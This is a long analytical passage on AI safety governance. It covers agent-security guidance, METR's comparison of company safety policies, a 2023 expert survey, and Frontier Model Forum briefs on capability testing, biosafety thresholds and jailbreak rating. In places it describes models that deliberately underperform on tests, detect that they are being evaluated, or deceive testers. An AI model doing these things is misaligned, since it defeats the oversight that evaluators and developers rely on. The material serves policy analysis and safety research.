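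The number of companies that adopt a practice matters much less than the number of separate decisions to adopt it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company adopts a worthwhile practice with probability 0.8 and a worthless one with probability 0.4. Each independent adoption then doubles the odds that the practice is worthwhile. If five companies decide separately, the odds rise by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and someone who began at 50% confidence should end up at about 97%. If four of the companies copied the fifth, the list of adopters would look the same, but there was only one real decision, so confidence should rise only to about 67%.

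The Singapore report says that leading labs have "independently converged" on isolating agents, but doesn't explain how it determined that they did so independently. There are several reasons to doubt that they were fully independent.

Many of the companies answered the same official questions at the same time. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 comments on agent security that companies and other groups sent to NIST in March 2026. The comments most often recommended least privilege combined with isolation and controls on the running agent. The companion report cites several of the same submissions, including Google's and Microsoft's. Commenters also drew on shared security frameworks, so some of their agreement probably comes from having learned the same lessons. Security engineers have tested those lessons in other kinds of software, but the overlap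 means the comments aren't 80 separate findings about agents.

Official guidance and company practice also overlap. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the footnote to its least-privilege advice cites an article by the consultancy PwC. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to foster "industry-led technical standards". When a company's practice reappears in a government text, the report's drafters may therefore be counting it twice. Some contributors were employees of developers whose documents the report cites as evidence. An IMDA official sat on the steering committee with the head of the Frontier Model Forum, which has its own brief on agent security. These contributors' knowledge surely improved the text, but they were not independent judges of it.

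Wallsten and Oh Lam are less worried about industry influence in general than about matters like agent identity, where several companies are promoting their own designs and the winner would gain a lasting advantage. The comments came from model developers, identity companies, cloud platforms and makers of monitoring tools, and no layer of the market is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the rules. Agreement among firms that sell such different things deserves some extra weight. Wallsten and Oh Lam also expect that even a voluntary NIST standard would become a benchmark in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. Companies would then adopt it because courts and customers expected it, so its spread would be very weak evidence that it works.

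#### A practice that companies may have got wrong together

The companion report's section on human oversight has a good example of companies agreeing on a practice that later looked weaker. It reports that major platforms independently chose to make agents stop and ask permission. OpenAI's Operator agent asked its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, and Amazon and the software company LangChain built similar checks. A survey of company practice alone would recommend these checks.

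The Singapore report found that requiring human approval for each action is "already showing strain". Perplexity and Anthropic both told NIST that people get used to the approval prompts and begin to approve without looking. Microsoft argued for sending human reviewers only the uncertain or high-impact cases. When Anthropic measured how people used its agents, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often, so their oversight had changed form. The report therefore favours a mix of tools, such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible steps. This better advice came from evidence of how people used the prompts, which a count of platforms could not have provided.

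#### What a measurement would add

The companion report cites no measured effect for least privilege. A developer could measure one more easily than a drug company can measure a drug's effect, since it can give the same agent the same tasks under different permissions. In the format that guideline makers use, the population might be coding agents working on realistic software tasks, the intervention might be permissions that change with each task, and the comparison might be permissions fixed at the start. The outcomes would include actions outside the agent's authority, damage from mistakes, tasks completed and interruptions for the user.

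Such a study would show how large the benefit is and what the drawbacks are. Tight limits might prevent many harmful actions with almost no drawbacks, or they might stop the agent so often that users switch the limits off. It is hard to tell which is true from companies' practice alone, because companies publish their designs more readily than their failures.

Developers needn't wait for the results before adopting the basic principle. An agent gains nothing from access it doesn't need, and the principle's long use in other software provides indirect support, so a panel could reasonably issue it as a good practice statement. The case is weaker for permissions that change from moment to moment, which are the new part for agents. IMDA notes that today's authorisation systems typically work with fixed, predefined permissions, and that solutions for agents are still in development. Much of the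 agreement the drafters describe is about the old principle and doesn't automatically extend to changing permissions.

### The less mature principles

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the ten principles differ in maturity but don't rate each one. They find the strongest agreement in design and development, where developers can borrow established security methods. Testing and deployment have fewer settled techniques, and human oversight is still developing. The open problems they list include self-improving agents and the security of agents' tool supply chains.

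Multi-agent stability is among the newest principles. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Singapore's digital minister said she expected multi-agent systems to come up at the meeting. Agents can cause trouble together even when each is doing its job. In an example from IMDA, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Mistakes can also spread, so a stock figure invented by one agent could lead others to order far too much.

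The companion report recommends that agent developers set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and map how errors might spread between agents or build up over time. It recommends that deployers test agents together even if each has passed its own tests. Its examples mostly limit the number of agents or the contact between them. Anthropic's system for managing agents caps how many can run at once and how many levels deep they can delegate a task, and Tencent's cloud business gives each agent its own operating-system kernel so that a failure in one doesn't reach the others.

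These are sensible precautions, but they cover only agents that one company runs. The drafters think no single party can deal with failures that build up across many companies' agents, and they cite a Cooperative AI Foundation report on how commercial secrecy complicates joint testing. IMDA says the more basic question of how far multi-agent systems bring qualitatively different risks is "still being studied".

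The boxes of practical advice omit this uncertainty, and all use the same format and the same direct instructions. A developer who read only the boxes would find "threat-model how risks propagate through the system" presented as firmly as the advice to limit an agent's permissions, with no sign that methods for limiting permissions are decades old while methods for modelling how risks propagate are still being developed.

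## METR's comparison of company safety policies and a 2023 survey of experts

The Singapore report on agents treated agreement among companies as a reason to recommend a practice. Two earlier projects measured agreement more directly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, identified the elements that companies' frontier safety policies have in common. In 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, surveyed experts on what the leading AI companies should do.

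### How the policies spread

METR also came up with the idea of these policies in 2023. Holden Karnofsky developed and pitched the idea with METR and later led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies work on safeguards more urgently. A company that has publicly tied a release to a safeguard has a reason to finish the safeguard.

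Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a test version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Later that month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies. Four more companies have signed since.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three policies that existed that August and listed the elements they shared. In the March 2025 edition, METR checked nine newer policies against a list of nine elements from the first three. METR updated the comparison in the December 2025 edition, after several companies had revised their policies.

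METR was therefore checking companies against a template it had helped design. Because the list came from the first three adopters, a different approach by a later company would show up only as a missing element. The companies also didn't all develop their policies independently. Nine of the twelve wrote theirs after the Seoul summit, and many modelled them on Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund.

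METR doesn't present the shared elements as advice. On its web page *Published company policies*, it warns readers not to take its list as an endorsement of the policies' contents. It has also drafted example frameworks, which it calls illustrations, not recommendations.

### Nine elements in twelve policies

The twelve companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver (South Korea) and G42 (United Arab Emirates).

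| Element | What METR looked for | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | 8 | 9 |
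| Conditions for halting development | A commitment to stop building such a model | 7 | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that don't understate what a model can do | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often the company runs tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Intended oversight inside and outside the company | 10 | 12 |
| Updating the policy | An intention to revise it, and a procedure | 12 | 12 |

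The counts rose slightly in nine months, partly because xAI replaced a draft with a finished policy. In both editions, METR counted nine policies that covered the timing of tests, but it added Meta and removed xAI in the later one.

The low count for *elicitation*, the effort to draw out everything a model can do, is the most worrying figure. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses during a test of bioweapons knowledge will look harmless, even though someone who later gets around the refusals will have access to the knowledge the test missed. Careful testers therefore use a version that rarely refuses, give it useful tools and sometimes train it further on the task. Magic and xAI have capability thresholds but no elicitation commitment that METR counted, so their models could cross a threshold without the tests showing it.

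The policies also differ in which dangers they cover. Most address biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers, while Cohere, which sells to businesses, concentrates on risks such as malware and discriminatory output. All the policies are supposed to keep risk at an acceptable level, but METR acknowledges that there is no consensus on what that level is.

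The table is also limited to companies that published a policy METR chose to include. A footnote to the March edition mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung, which METR left out of the count. The share of all companies building advanced models could therefore be quite different from "eight of twelve."

### The same element in different words

METR prints excerpts from the policies under each element, and these are more informative than the counts. Five of the eight policies in the December count for halting development show the range:

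| Company | When it applies | What the company commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Stop development |
| Microsoft | Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate | Pause development and deployment until safeguards catch up |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the "critical" threshold before OpenAI has specified safeguards to match | Halt further development |
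| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | Treat the risk as acceptable if, for example, safeguards are adequate |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Have "mechanisms to pause development" |

Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commit to stopping. Google DeepMind describes when it may continue and only implies that it would otherwise stop. One of its examples of acceptable risk is a case where it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. NVIDIA does not specify what would make a pause necessary.

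The excerpts on halting deployment vary just as much. Before releasing a model, xAI requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. At OpenAI, an internal safety group can recommend more safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. xAI's rule is much easier for an outsider to check, though a model that lied in 49% of test cases would meet its honesty requirement.

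On elicitation, the version of Anthropic's policy that METR counted tells testers to assume that attackers can get past a model's refusals or steal its weights. It requires them to test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to do at least some basic fine-tuning. Google DeepMind says "we seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding", meaning the tools and software around it. An auditor could check whether Anthropic had met its requirements, but would find it much harder to establish whether Google DeepMind's scaffolding was appropriate.

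METR warns that some policies differ substantially, but a count gives every policy the same weight, and people tend to quote the count.

### What has changed since December 2025

METR's table is out of date for Anthropic. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since.

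Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including conversation filters, controls on who gets exemptions, and security for the model weights. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now a recommendation to the industry.

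Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** No competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** All rivals with comparable models can make strong arguments of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

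Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic (2026) gave two main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, one company might not be able to meet the stricter requirements alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast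 the field moves.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. A footnote in the old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones, so the promise was always weaker than many people believed. Because crossing a threshold could trigger a pause, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. Williams and Freund welcome the new public risk reports, but point out that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, and they worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change as the end of hard commitments, though he would rather Anthropic back away from them openly than silently.

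Seven of METR's nine elements probably survive in Anthropic's new policy, and accountability looks stronger, since some risk reports must now go to outside reviewers. The other two elements, which concern halting, are doubtful. If a commitment that depends on competitors doesn't count, the number of policies with conditions for halting development falls from eight to seven. Excluding Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's vague passages too would leave five, assuming the other companies' policies haven't changed.

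Google DeepMind has also updated its framework, publishing version 3.1 in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now assesses some risks before they reach a critical level and has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse.

New laws have also complicated the counting. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets requirements in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three risk areas METR lists for the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Anyone updating METR's table would have to decide which document to count as each company's policy.

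### What 51 experts endorsed in 2023

No company had a frontier safety policy in the spring of 2023, so researchers surveyed experts instead. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and elsewhere, and 51 (55%) responded between 26 April and 8 May. Respondents gave their views on 50 statements about what companies should do if they aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey called these companies "AGI labs".

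The researchers based the statements on practices labs already followed or planned, published proposals, and conversations with colleagues. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Highest agreement | Mean | Lowest agreement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other labs before deployment | 0.4 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoid large jumps in capability | 0.6 |
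| Commission third-party model audits | 1.8 | Let other labs scrutinise models | 0.7 |
| Restrict how people can use models | 1.8 | Notify people a model will harm | 0.9 |
| Commission outside experts to attack models | 1.8 | Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |

The average across all 50 statements was 1.39. Most respondents agreed with each practice except notifying other labs, which about 42% supported. Most of the less popular practices would require a company to disclose something to outsiders, although third-party audits were very popular.

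Experts found it easy to agree because the statements were vague. One said that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions", which is hard to oppose. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, and considered this a strength because others could work out the details of widely supported practices later. Respondents also took a median of only 11 minutes to complete the survey, or about 15 seconds per statement. They did not have to rank the practices or say what they would give up to have them, the tasks on which a guideline panel spends most of its time.

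About half of the respondents worked at AI labs, so the sample leaned towards people with a stake in the answers. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind and one was at Anthropic. None listed OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft as an affiliation, though 18 respondents stayed anonymous. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of experts was probably biased towards people they knew. They suggest that later surveys include specialists in fields such as aviation and nuclear safety.

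On average, lab employees agreed with the statements more than academics did (1.54 against 1.16). That is mildly reassuring, since they would have to follow the practices. But the survey's significance test pooled all the ratings, and one person's many ratings aren't independent, so the test overstates the certainty of the difference. Lab employees were less supportive than academics of notifying governments (0.5 against 1.5), but the groups were too small for this gap to be statistically significant.

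The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It found no public sign that any lab had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, though OpenAI had announced plans for outside audits. Four months after the survey, Anthropic published the first company safety policy, and the debate moved from whether labs should test for dangerous capabilities to which results should stop a release. Company policies, and the EU and Californian rules that build on them, have largely replaced expert opinion as the reference point for good practice.

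### What the counts show about pausing

A company can compare its own policy with METR's list to find gaps, as Schuett and colleagues hoped labs would do with theirs. If all twelve companies promise some form of oversight, a thirteenth will struggle to argue that oversight is unreasonable. But counts of promises and endorsements don't measure whether a practice reduces risk, or whether anyone carries it out. Anthropic (2026) still publishes a review of its first year under its own policy, which found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, a problem that no count of policies would have shown.

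Both projects cover pausing development. In the survey, the statement that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" scored 1.6. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve policies. But within three months, the company that had published the first such policy dropped its general commitment to pause because it didn't expect rivals to do the same.

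On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. OpenAI's policy calls for a halt at the "critical" level if matching safeguards haven't been specified.

Experts raised the difficulty with pausing at a one-hour workshop that the survey team held on 5 May 2023, which 21 of those invited attended. Asked what stood in the way of good practice, participants said that a lab might give up profit for safety only if other labs did too, and that each lab could tell itself a less responsible company would otherwise get there first. Anthropic gave much the same reasons in 2026. The survey's 50 statements covered what labs should do, but none covered what a lab should do if its competitors refused.

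## The Frontier Model Forum's issue briefs and technical reports

Six of the twelve companies in METR's table also write guidance together through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its documents mostly cover how to carry out a frontier safety policy, which METR's list of shared elements does not address.

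### Members, board and money

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations. According to its *Our mission* page, it doesn't lobby, and its members' fees pay for its work. A board of representatives from its members oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* lists six board members. Four of them, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, work in policy or public affairs. Microsoft's representative is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director at its cloud division. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure would be $500,000 per company if the six had contributed equally. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million fund for outside research, financed by the four founding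 companies and several philanthropists.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, it must also acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing them, and have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release. The company must support outside evaluations, take part in workshops and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

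The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Based on the Singapore Consensus's estimate of the gap between open and closed models, several non-members could probably meet this technical test. But the latest membership list, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), has the same six American companies as in 2024. It does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

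The founders also planned for outside advice. In *Our purpose* (2023), they said they would set up an Advisory Board drawn from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. The Forum's current account of its governance mentions only the operating board.

### What it publishes

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed this output at the end of July 2026:

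| Type | Number | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs | 18 | Defining terms, sorting options and recording early agreement, usually on one narrow topic |
| Technical reports | 5 | Explaining how to carry out the main parts of a frontier safety policy |
| Comments to US government bodies | 5 | Responding to official requests and drafts, including NIST's |
| Testimony to Congress | 1 | A House subcommittee hearing on AI security |
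| Research updates | 1 | Nuclear security |

The first briefs covered basics, such as what red teaming is and how to measure the computing power used in training. Newer ones are more specialised and include one on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The technical reports are more ambitious than the issue briefs. When the Frontier Model Forum introduced the series in April 2025, it noted that companies agreed on the general structure of a safety policy but varied a lot in how they implemented it. The Forum wanted the reports to describe these approaches, harmonise them so that outsiders could compare one company's assurances with another's, and support the development of standards.

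### How the Forum produces its documents

The Forum relies mainly on meetings to inform its briefs. Its annual report describes bi-monthly working groups in which biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies discussed threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards. These meetings helped inform three of the briefs. For the brief on biosafety thresholds, the Forum also spoke with people from universities, industry and government.

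The technical reports also draw on published work. The one on capability assessments ends with a list of its main sources, including members' own safety policies, lessons from the UK's AI Security Institute, a NIST draft, a Google paper, a RAND working paper and METR's advice on elicitation. The list is sensible, but the report does not explain how the writers searched for sources or what they left out.

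The capability report, the two 2025 biosafety briefs discussed below and the 2026 brief on incidents also name no authors, don't list the experts consulted, and report no votes or declarations of interest. The main interest is obvious, since the members pay for the work, but readers can't tell whether a recommendation came from a virologist, a security engineer or a lawyer. WHO published that kind of detail about its panel.

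### Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how to assess whether a new model has reached a capability threshold, which is the question a safety policy depends on. It covers tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and the ability to do AI research autonomously. The Forum describes the report as a snapshot of current practice and lets developers adapt the methods, but the procedure follows a fairly clear order.

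The developer first works with specialists to write out how a disaster might happen, for example what a novice would have to do to obtain, grow and release a pathogen. It then uses these scenarios to decide which tests are worth running.

The developer then decides which models to test. Some companies exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute, unless their training was unusual, such as training on biological sequences. Companies that train many models may also watch benchmark scores during training for sudden jumps. Early testing matters most for abilities that could do harm before release, such as acting autonomously or deceiving testers, and for abilities that a sophisticated thief would want.

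The cheapest formal test is a *relative capability assessment*, which compares the new model with one the developer has already assessed. It consists mostly of automated benchmarks and can take a few days. A model can pass in two ways:

- It scores below a model that the developer judged safe without safeguards.
- It scores about the same as a model that safeguards made safe, and it will get similar safeguards.

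Testers have to prompt both models the same way and check that the questions haven't leaked into the training data. They also have to find out whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

If the new model beats every model in the comparison, the next step depends on how close it may be to a threshold. A modest gain far from the threshold may need no further testing. However, several modest gains could add up to a large one without any single gain being big enough to cause concern. The Forum says developers can guard against this by setting in advance an increase in performance, or a period of time, that automatically triggers a fuller assessment.

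The next test is a *bottleneck assessment*, in which experts identify the steps that stop most would-be attackers, such as hands-on laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model can get a novice past them. If at least one important bottleneck remains, the developer can treat the risk as low. Testers usually compare the novice with a human expert, so a novice who still performs well below PhD level with the model's help is evidence that the bottleneck remains.

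Elicitation matters most here. The Forum recommends using low-refusal versions of the model and leaving a margin of safety for better techniques that outsiders may discover after release. For a model near a threshold, the work takes a few days to a couple of weeks. It can still go wrong if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck, or if an attacker combines two models that are each harmless alone.

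Of the methods in the report, a *threat simulation assessment* is the most like a clinical trial. Novices attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous procedure, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's *uplift*. The Forum recommends control groups, random assignment, enough participants and, where appropriate, blinding.

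Recruiting enough participants is hard. If, hypothetically, 10% of novices succeeded without the model and 20% succeeded with it, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few companies could do this for every release, and the Forum suggests that such studies may work better as periodic checks on general risk than as tests of individual models.

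The Forum reports that most developers keep the assessment team separate from the team that built the model. It also describes a designated decision-maker who can stop a release or a training run and who formally accepts any remaining risk. Some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before they start testing, as Cochrane's reviewers did. The Forum warns that this may sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover design flaws halfway through. That is a weak reason to skip it, since testers could change the plan and record why.

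### What the procedure leaves open

The procedure is much better at clearing weak models than at judging strong ones, because a low score on a sound test is good evidence that a model can't do something, while a high score only means that the developer moves on to a harder test. As models improve, more of them score high on the benchmarks and bottleneck tests, so more decisions depend on threat simulations. These are the newest of the three methods, and the Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed way to estimate real-world risk from their results. Anthropic's ambiguous biology trial is an example of this difficulty.

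The Forum also gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to require more safeguards, as it acknowledges in the closing pages. A company could follow every step and still have to decide for itself what result should stop a release.

The Forum also does not rank its advice by importance. Its wording shows only how common a practice is, from things that "most" developers do to things that "some" have begun to try. The Forum presents both separate assessment teams and real-time dashboards of benchmark scores as options, although lacking separate teams is a far more serious problem than lacking dashboards.

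Parts of the report are also out of date. In April 2025 the Forum treated models that recognise tests as mainly a future concern, but by 2026 Apollo Research had found its results on Claude 4.6 unreliable because the model could tell it was being tested.

### One biosafety threshold in six wordings

The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published three weeks after the capability report, identifies "non-expert uplift" as the one biosafety threshold its members agree on. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

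An appendix quotes each member's policy as it stood in May 2025. The relevant passages compare like this:

| Company | Who gets the help | Compared with | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't a subject expert | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material uplift" |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | Online resources of 2023 | "Significantly assist" |
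| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Not stated | "Substantial increase" in ability to cause mass casualties |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other publicly available research or tools | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled person | Not stated | "Significantly lowers the barriers" |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |

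The members clearly have the same scenario in mind, but they measure it differently, and the third column could change the answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 20% with today's tools, and 25% with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with 2021 tools, but 5 compared with today's. One company could therefore announce that its model had crossed the threshold while another, with an identical model, reported little change.

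A fixed-year baseline keeps the standard from slipping as each new model raises the point of comparison for the next, while a current baseline shows what a new release adds. The Forum considers the choice an open question, and its next technical report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published a month later, did not settle it.

The brief doesn't define "significant" either, and the Forum suggests that members may want to agree on a meaning. It also points out that information may not be enough to make a weapon, because an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. Reaching the threshold should therefore mainly prompt more assessment or safeguards.

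The Forum advises developers to combine evidence from several evaluations. It lists five abilities that would be strong signs of risk: generating or assessing ideas for biological threats, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping to design a weapon, helping to release it, and carrying out biological research autonomously. But it doesn't know which combination should be treated as conclusive.

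"Emerging consensus" is a fair description of this, but the consensus is mainly among the Forum's six members. The Forum found it by comparing their policies, which were not written entirely independently. The outside experts who joined the discussions add some weight, though nobody can say how much without knowing what they argued. A shared scenario is still useful because developers can build tests for it together and regulators can ask every company the same question.

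### What to publish about dangerous tests

Companies face a real dilemma when they report biosafety tests. Outsiders can't check a result without details, but the details may help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, sorts the information by who should see it:

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, who took part, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
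| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | The developer and a few others who need to act on it | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

Information is shared with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't help anyone cause harm. Whether some details are shared also depends on the test results. For example, a report would normally name the models tested, but not if that would point attackers to one with an unpatched weakness.

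The hardest case is elicitation. If a company reports that its model did badly on a virology test, outsiders need to know how hard the testers tried. According to a footnote, many experts wanted these details made public, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that companies publish rough measures, such as hours spent. It also reports that some experts think a company should disclose more when it claims that its model *lacks* an ability, because others need to check the claim and a model without the ability gives attackers less to exploit.

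These footnotes are more informative about disagreement than anything in the Singapore Consensus. They also show how seeking consensus can weaken a standard. Many experts favoured more openness, but some objected, and the brief recommended the less open option. It doesn't identify the objectors or give their reasons, which could have been fear of misuse, commercial secrecy or both.

The Forum's members haven't fully met even its public tier, Tier 1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests. None of the three reports gave an example question from a benchmark, although Tier 1 asks for one, with dangerous details removed if necessary. None fully described its elicitation, but the Forum's brief allows that omission.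 All three companies reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that the AI Safety Fund helped to pay for, so the Forum may have influenced what its members measure more than what they disclose.

### Cyberattacks, agents and incidents in 2026

The 2026 documents cover areas where the risks are changing faster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) applies the threshold approach to cyberattacks. Every member's policy names cyberattacks as a key risk, but the Forum acknowledges that setting thresholds and developing safeguards for them can be challenging. One difficulty is that the same skill lets an attacker find a flaw in software and lets the software's owner find and fix it.

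In June, the Forum published a brief on emerging security practices for agents. It had already commented in March on the US government's questions about agent security, in the same round that produced many of the submissions behind Singapore's report on agents. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) followed in July and considers agents that can operate specialised biology software. The combination may have abilities that neither part shows when tested alone. The 2025 assessment methods mostly test one model at a time, so they could miss these abilities, but the Forum still describes the concerns as preliminary.

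The May brief on incidents distinguishes three activities that people tend to confuse. *Information sharing* is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange about threats and weaknesses. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying an authority after something has gone wrong, often because the law requires it. *Incident response* is containing the damage. The distinction is useful because a company that reports an incident promptly may still have nobody ready to deal with it.

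The Forum has direct experience of the first activity. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which recipients may use only for safety and security. Setting up the arrangement took legal work to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and reports concrete improvements at member companies, but the brief gives no examples or figures.

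Its advice to the people who design reporting rules deserves more caution:

- Definitions of a reportable incident should be narrow and precise, and should draw on input from the companies that will have to report.
- Deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis.
- Voluntary sharing shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report.

There are good arguments for each point. Vague definitions can overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and companies will share less if every disclosure could become a legal matter. But each point also reduces the members' own legal burden, and the brief gives much less attention to the risk that a narrow definition or a slow deadline keeps a serious incident from regulators. A regulator could solve the deadline problem by asking for a short early notice and a full analysis later.

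In November the Forum published a method for rating *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a common scale, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend time on minor problems before addressing a dangerous one.

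The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks. It sorts them into tiers by combining scores for four things:

- how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
- how easily people can use it
- how easily they can discover it

Anthropic had earlier proposed a draft scale with nearly the same four factors and five levels, from informational to critical. Each level was meant to be several times more serious than the last.

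The process is better than for the earlier briefs. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It is also accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. Five of the six members, all except Meta, supplied statements supporting the launch.

### Companies writing their own norms

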